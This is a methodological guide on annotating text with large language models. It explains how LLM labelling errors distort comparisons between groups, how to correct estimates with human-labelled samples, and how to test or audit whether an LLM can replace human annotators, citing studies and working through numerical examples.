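Label errors also distort comparisons between groups. If the error rates are the same for two newspapers, the measured difference between them is smaller than the true one. With the rates above, a true gap of 10 points shows up as 8.5, though a researcher who finds a gap can still trust its direction.

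Unequal error rates can make two equal shares look different. Suppose both newspapers devote 20% of their stories to business, but the second covers technology firms heavily and the model mislabels 10% of its non-business stories as Business. The measured shares are then 22% for the first newspaper and 26% for the second. With 1,000 stories from each, the usual significance test gives a p-value of about 0.04, and the researcher publishes a difference that doesn't exist. Collecting 10,000 stories from each would make the false result look more certain. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) makes the same distinction for regressions, where near-random errors mainly weaken the estimated effects but errors that follow a pattern bias the estimates however large the dataset is.

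### Correcting an estimate with a human-labelled sample

A researcher can remove this distortion by having people label a random sample of the texts. Count a label as 1 if it puts the text in the class and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

corrected share = average LLM label on all texts + average of (human label − LLM label) on the sample

If an LLM labels 22% of 10,000 stories Business, and people also label a random sample of 500, the error rates above mean that the sample would typically contain 10 business stories that the LLM missed and 20 other stories that it wrongly labeled Business. The average difference between the human and LLM labels is (10 − 20) / 500 = −0.02, so the corrected share is 22% − 2% = 20%.

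The corrected estimate of the business share is also more precise than one from the 500 human labels alone, with a margin of error of about 2.1 percentage points instead of about 3.5. Matching that precision with human labels alone would take about 1,340 of them.

Statisticians have developed this idea into general methods that also work for regressions. *Beyond Hard Labels* describes two of them, prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning. For a simple share and a random sample, both reduce to the sum above. *Beyond Hard Labels* also argues that researchers should keep the LLM's probability for each label, where available, because storing only the most probable label can make the corrected estimate less precise. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists software for such corrections, including the R package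 dsl.

Researchers can sample some texts at a higher rate than others, as long as they know each text's chance of selection and no chance is zero. If people label half of the texts on which the LLM is unsure and 2% of the rest, each difference between the human and LLM labels represents 2 texts in the first group and 50 in the second. A sample of only the unsure texts would miss the mistakes the LLM makes when it is confident. *Metric Match* (2026) notes that researchers typically use a random subset.

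The precision of an estimate depends almost entirely on the number of texts people label, so a percentage of the collection is a poor guide to how many to label. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* suggests labelling 5% to 10% by hand, but 5% of 2,000 texts is only 100, which leaves a wide margin of error, and 5% of a million is 50,000, far more than most projects need.

The correction helps little if the model is inaccurate. In its basic form, it improves on the human labels alone only if the LLM's error rate is below roughly p × (1 − p), where p is the class's share of the texts. For a class that makes up 20% of the texts, the limit is 16%, and most current models easily stay below that on topics and sentiment. For a class that makes up 1%, the limit is about 1%. More refined versions estimate how much weight to give the LLM's labels and rely mostly on the human labels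 if the LLM's are poor.

Dobi and colleagues use an older formula, the Rogan–Gladen correction, which solves the equation for the reported share:

p = (reported share − f) / (r − f)

In the example, (0.22 − 0.05) / (0.9 − 0.05) = 0.20. People must estimate r and f on texts from the same collection, because a model that rarely errs on one newspaper may err often on another. Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure internally, but applies the correction when the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the reported share. The 5% in the example is well over that limit.

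### Wrong conclusions in 37 replicated tasks

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often LLM labels lead researchers to a wrong conclusion. They collected 37 annotation tasks from 21 datasets and had 18 models produce 13 million labels. For each of 2,361 hypotheses, they divided the texts into two groups, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos, and tested whether a label was significantly more common in one. They ran each test with both the human labels and the LLM labels and compared the results.

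| Source of labels | Found a difference that human labels didn't | Missed a difference | Reversed a difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The first column of percentages covers hypotheses for which the human labels showed no significant difference, and the next two cover hypotheses for which the human labels did show one. The overall risk is half the sum of the three percentages. This gives both kinds of hypothesis equal weight, so it doesn't mean that 31% of published findings based on GPT-4o's labels are wrong.

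Random labels produced far fewer false differences than GPT-4o's labels did, although they are useless for finding real ones. GPT-4o's errors must often have affected one group more than the other, as in the example of the two newspapers, while random errors affect both groups alike. For several tasks and models, LLM labels also led to more wrong conclusions than human labels did after the researchers added the same number of errors at random.

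Part of the 31% comes from the way the study defines a conclusion. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the LLM labels 0.06, that counts as a wrong conclusion, although the two results are nearly the same. Error rates approached 70% near the 0.05 threshold but remained substantial far from it, so borderline cases can't explain all the errors. The researchers had also removed texts on which annotators disagreed, which would lower the error rate because the remaining texts were clearer.

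Higher accuracy lowered the risk of wrong conclusions but did not remove it. On a task of judging whether tweets were relevant, labels with an F1 of 0.96 still led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time. On one of the essay tasks, labels with an F1 of 0.93 did so 50% of the time. The risk also varied by task, from 5% for recognising humour to over 65% for some models on ideology and framing, and was unrelated to how well the human annotators agreed. GPT-4o was the most reliable of the 18 models. Models from 2026 are more accurate and probably safer, but these results don't suggest that a few more points of accuracy would solve the problem.

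A dishonest researcher could choose a model and a prompt to get the result they want. For 94% of the hypotheses on which the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt in the study produced a statistically significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70%. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers fix the model and the prompt before seeing any results, and report every combination they tried.

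In the same study, a correction method called confidence-driven inference, using 100 human labels, reduced the rate of false differences to the intended 5%, compared with 30% to 38% for uncorrected LLM labels. But the corrected analyses missed far more real differences, with miss rates 60 percentage points higher in some cases. Using 1,000 human labels alone gave an overall risk of about 20%, lower on average than any method that used LLM labels.

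This seems to contradict the example in which a correction made 500 human labels as informative as 1,340. The example assumed labels that were 94% accurate, while the models in the study had an F1 well below 0.8 on many tasks, so their labels added less information. The 1,000 human labels could also make up as much as 70% of a dataset, which made it easier to reproduce the conclusion from the full set. A sample of 1,000 from a million texts would miss more of the small differences detectable in the full collection.

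### The alternative annotator test

Before labelling a whole collection, a researcher can test whether the LLM could take one annotator's place. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure that needs no gold labels:

1. At least three people and the LLM label the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen texts.
2. The researcher sets one person aside and checks, for each text, whether the LLM or that person agrees with more of the remaining people.
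3. The researcher calculates the share of texts on which the LLM does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the LLM. Ties count towards both.
4. A significance test checks whether the LLM's share exceeds the person's share minus an allowance. The allowance is 0.2 if the annotators are experts, 0.15 if they are trained and 0.1 if they are crowd workers.
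5. The researcher repeats steps 2 to 4 for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The LLM passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose three trained annotators label 100 AG News stories. With the first annotator set aside, the LLM and that annotator tie on 80 stories, the LLM does better on 8 and the annotator does better on 12. The LLM therefore does at least as well as the annotator on 88% of stories, and the annotator does at least as well as the LLM on 92%. With the allowance of 0.15, the p-value is about 0.008. With three annotators, the LLM passes if two p-values are below about 0.018, so it would pass with a similar result against one of the other two. With the allowance for crowd workers, 0.1, the p-value would be about 0.09 and the LLM would not win against the first annotator.

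The allowance reflects cost, since LLM labels are much cheaper than human labels, especially those from experts. It lets an LLM pass while doing somewhat worse than the people it replaces, as in this example, so a researcher should choose the allowance before seeing the results.

Calderon and colleagues tested six LLMs on ten datasets. With zero-shot prompts, GPT-4o beat nine of ten crowd workers at judging sentiment in restaurant reviews. No model passed at rating summaries until the prompt included examples. The models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now old.

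A good LLM may fail the test if the annotators often disagree, because the remaining annotators give no clear standard and the results are too noisy. If the annotators are careless, a mediocre LLM may beat them. Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how well the annotators agreed and, if agreement is low, to use an allowance below 0.1 and more texts.

An LLM could also pass this test by doing as well as a typical annotator overall, yet mislabel one newspaper's stories more often than another's. Baumann and colleagues found that good results on the test did not guarantee correct conclusions in later analyses.

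### Testing whether an LLM blends in

He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, test whether an LLM would be noticeable in a group of annotators. They calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the people, then replace each person in turn with the LLM and recalculate it. They repeat this on about 300 random resamples of the texts and compare the average alpha with and without the LLM. They use an equivalence test, which looks for evidence that the difference is smaller than a set margin in both directions. An ordinary significance test is less useful here because failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none. They base the margin on how much alpha differs between two separate groups of people.

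GPT-4o mini passed the test on ratings of films from the MovieLens collection (p = 0.004) but failed it on judging the truth of political statements from PolitiFact (p = 0.155). He et al. conclude that LLMs are better suited to matters of taste than to fact-checking.

| | Film ratings | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha among people | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha with the LLM in one person's place | 0.199 | 0.100 |
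| Alpha with random labels in one person's place | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Average margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |

The evidence for that conclusion is weak because people hardly agreed on either task. On the political statements, even random labels changed alpha by only 0.008, well inside the average margin, and came closer to passing the test (p = 0.092) than the LLM's labels did. One bad annotator among 43 who barely agree has almost no effect on alpha, so the test had little to detect. The margin also varied so much between repeats that it was probably close to zero in some of them.

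The calculation also wrongly treats each resample as a new observation, so drawing more resamples can produce a smaller p-value from the same texts and could turn a failure into a pass. On the film ratings, the p-values did tend to fall as the researchers drew more resamples.

An LLM also fails an equivalence test if it raises agreement by more than the margin. This makes sense if the aim is to reproduce the variety of human opinion, but not if the aim is one good label per text.

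Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, address several of these problems. The team includes all three researchers behind the alternative annotator test. Their version also works if different people label different texts, as long as each text has at least three labels. Each resample draws texts at random and three human labels for each, swaps one label for the LLM's, and compares alpha before and after. The allowed loss is a tenth of the people's disagreement:

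allowed loss = 0.1 × (1 − alpha among people)

If alpha among people is 0.72, the allowed loss is 0.028, so the mixed group needs an alpha above 0.692. The LLM passes if the mixed group's alpha is above that limit in at least 95% of the resamples.

This design would suit the AG News stories in *NoisyAG-News*, where different people labelled different stories and agreed well enough to give a meaningful result. Omar and colleagues recommend an alpha of at least 0.2 among the human labellers, because in their simulations an LLM that answered at random sometimes passed when that alpha was below 0.1.

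In simulations with 100 texts, the test accepted 88% of the LLMs that were better than the people and fewer than 5% of those that were worse. On a set of photographs with known answers, it accepted eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

On 20 real datasets of text, images, audio and video, 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs passed when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The number rose to 95 when each model used whichever prompt worked best, but that figure is somewhat inflated because the same data were used to choose the prompt and to judge it. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt, and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17. Every model passed on sentiment in restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where people's alpha was 0.90 and fell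 to 0.61 with the best model.

The test can't detect a mistake that people and the LLM share, such as a common misreading of the instructions. An LLM can also pass if its labels match the majority's but not those of a smaller group of annotators with a different view. For studies where that matters, Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately within each group.

### How many texts to audit

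Many projects can afford only one or two annotators, which rules out these tests. They can still audit the LLM by having a person label a random sample and counting how often the two agree. The 95% margin of error for a share a measured on n texts is:

margin = 1.96 × √(a × (1 − a) / n)

If the LLM matches the person on 92% of 400 texts, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / 400) = 0.027, or about ±2.7 points. Agreement on the whole collection is plausibly between 89% and 95%. Halving the margin takes four times as many texts.

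| Texts audited | Margin around 92% agreement |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5.3 points |
| 400 | 2.7 points |
| 1,600 | 1.3 points |
| 2,830 | 1.0 point |

The size of each class matters more than the size of the collection, which makes little difference unless the sample is a large part of it. If 5% of the texts belong to the class of interest, a sample of 400 contains about 20 of them, and a recall of 90% measured on those 20 is uncertain by about 13 points. The researcher can check precision more efficiently by drawing, for example, 200 texts that the LLM put in the class. Missed texts are harder to find. If a person reads 200 of the texts that the LLM left out and finds no mistakes, up to about 1.5% of the texts left out could still belong to the class, which would be more than a quarter of the class.

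An audit of one task doesn't show how well a model will label another, even within the same dataset. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Pangakis and Wolken (2024) had GPT-4 repeat 27 annotation tasks from 11 datasets that weren't openly available. The median F1 was 0.71, but precision or recall was below 0.5 on nine tasks. Two tasks that used the same political speeches had F1 scores of 0.26 and 0.81.

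Their workflow uses separate texts for improving the prompt and for judging it. GPT-4 first labels 250 texts that people have already labelled, and the researcher revises the instructions after looking at its mistakes. GPT-4 then labels 1,000 fresh texts, and the researcher judges the prompt only on those. A researcher who keeps revising the prompt until it does well on the audit sample no longer knows how well it will do on other texts. The person labelling the sample shouldn't see the LLM's answers, because people accept many labels that they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

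An audit can also compare two models, but small differences can arise by chance. Suppose one model matches 92% of 400 human labels and a cheaper one matches 90%. The comparison depends only on the texts where exactly one model matches the human label. If there are 30 such texts, the first model is right on 19 and the cheaper one on 11. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction, about one time in five, so the cheaper model may be just as good.

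The audit's result holds only for the model and texts it covered. Dobi and colleagues keep checking random samples after launch because providers update their models and the content on Pinterest changes. When Pinterest's figures jump unexpectedly, they have the LLM label the same items again and send the items that most affect the estimate to human experts before treating the change as real.
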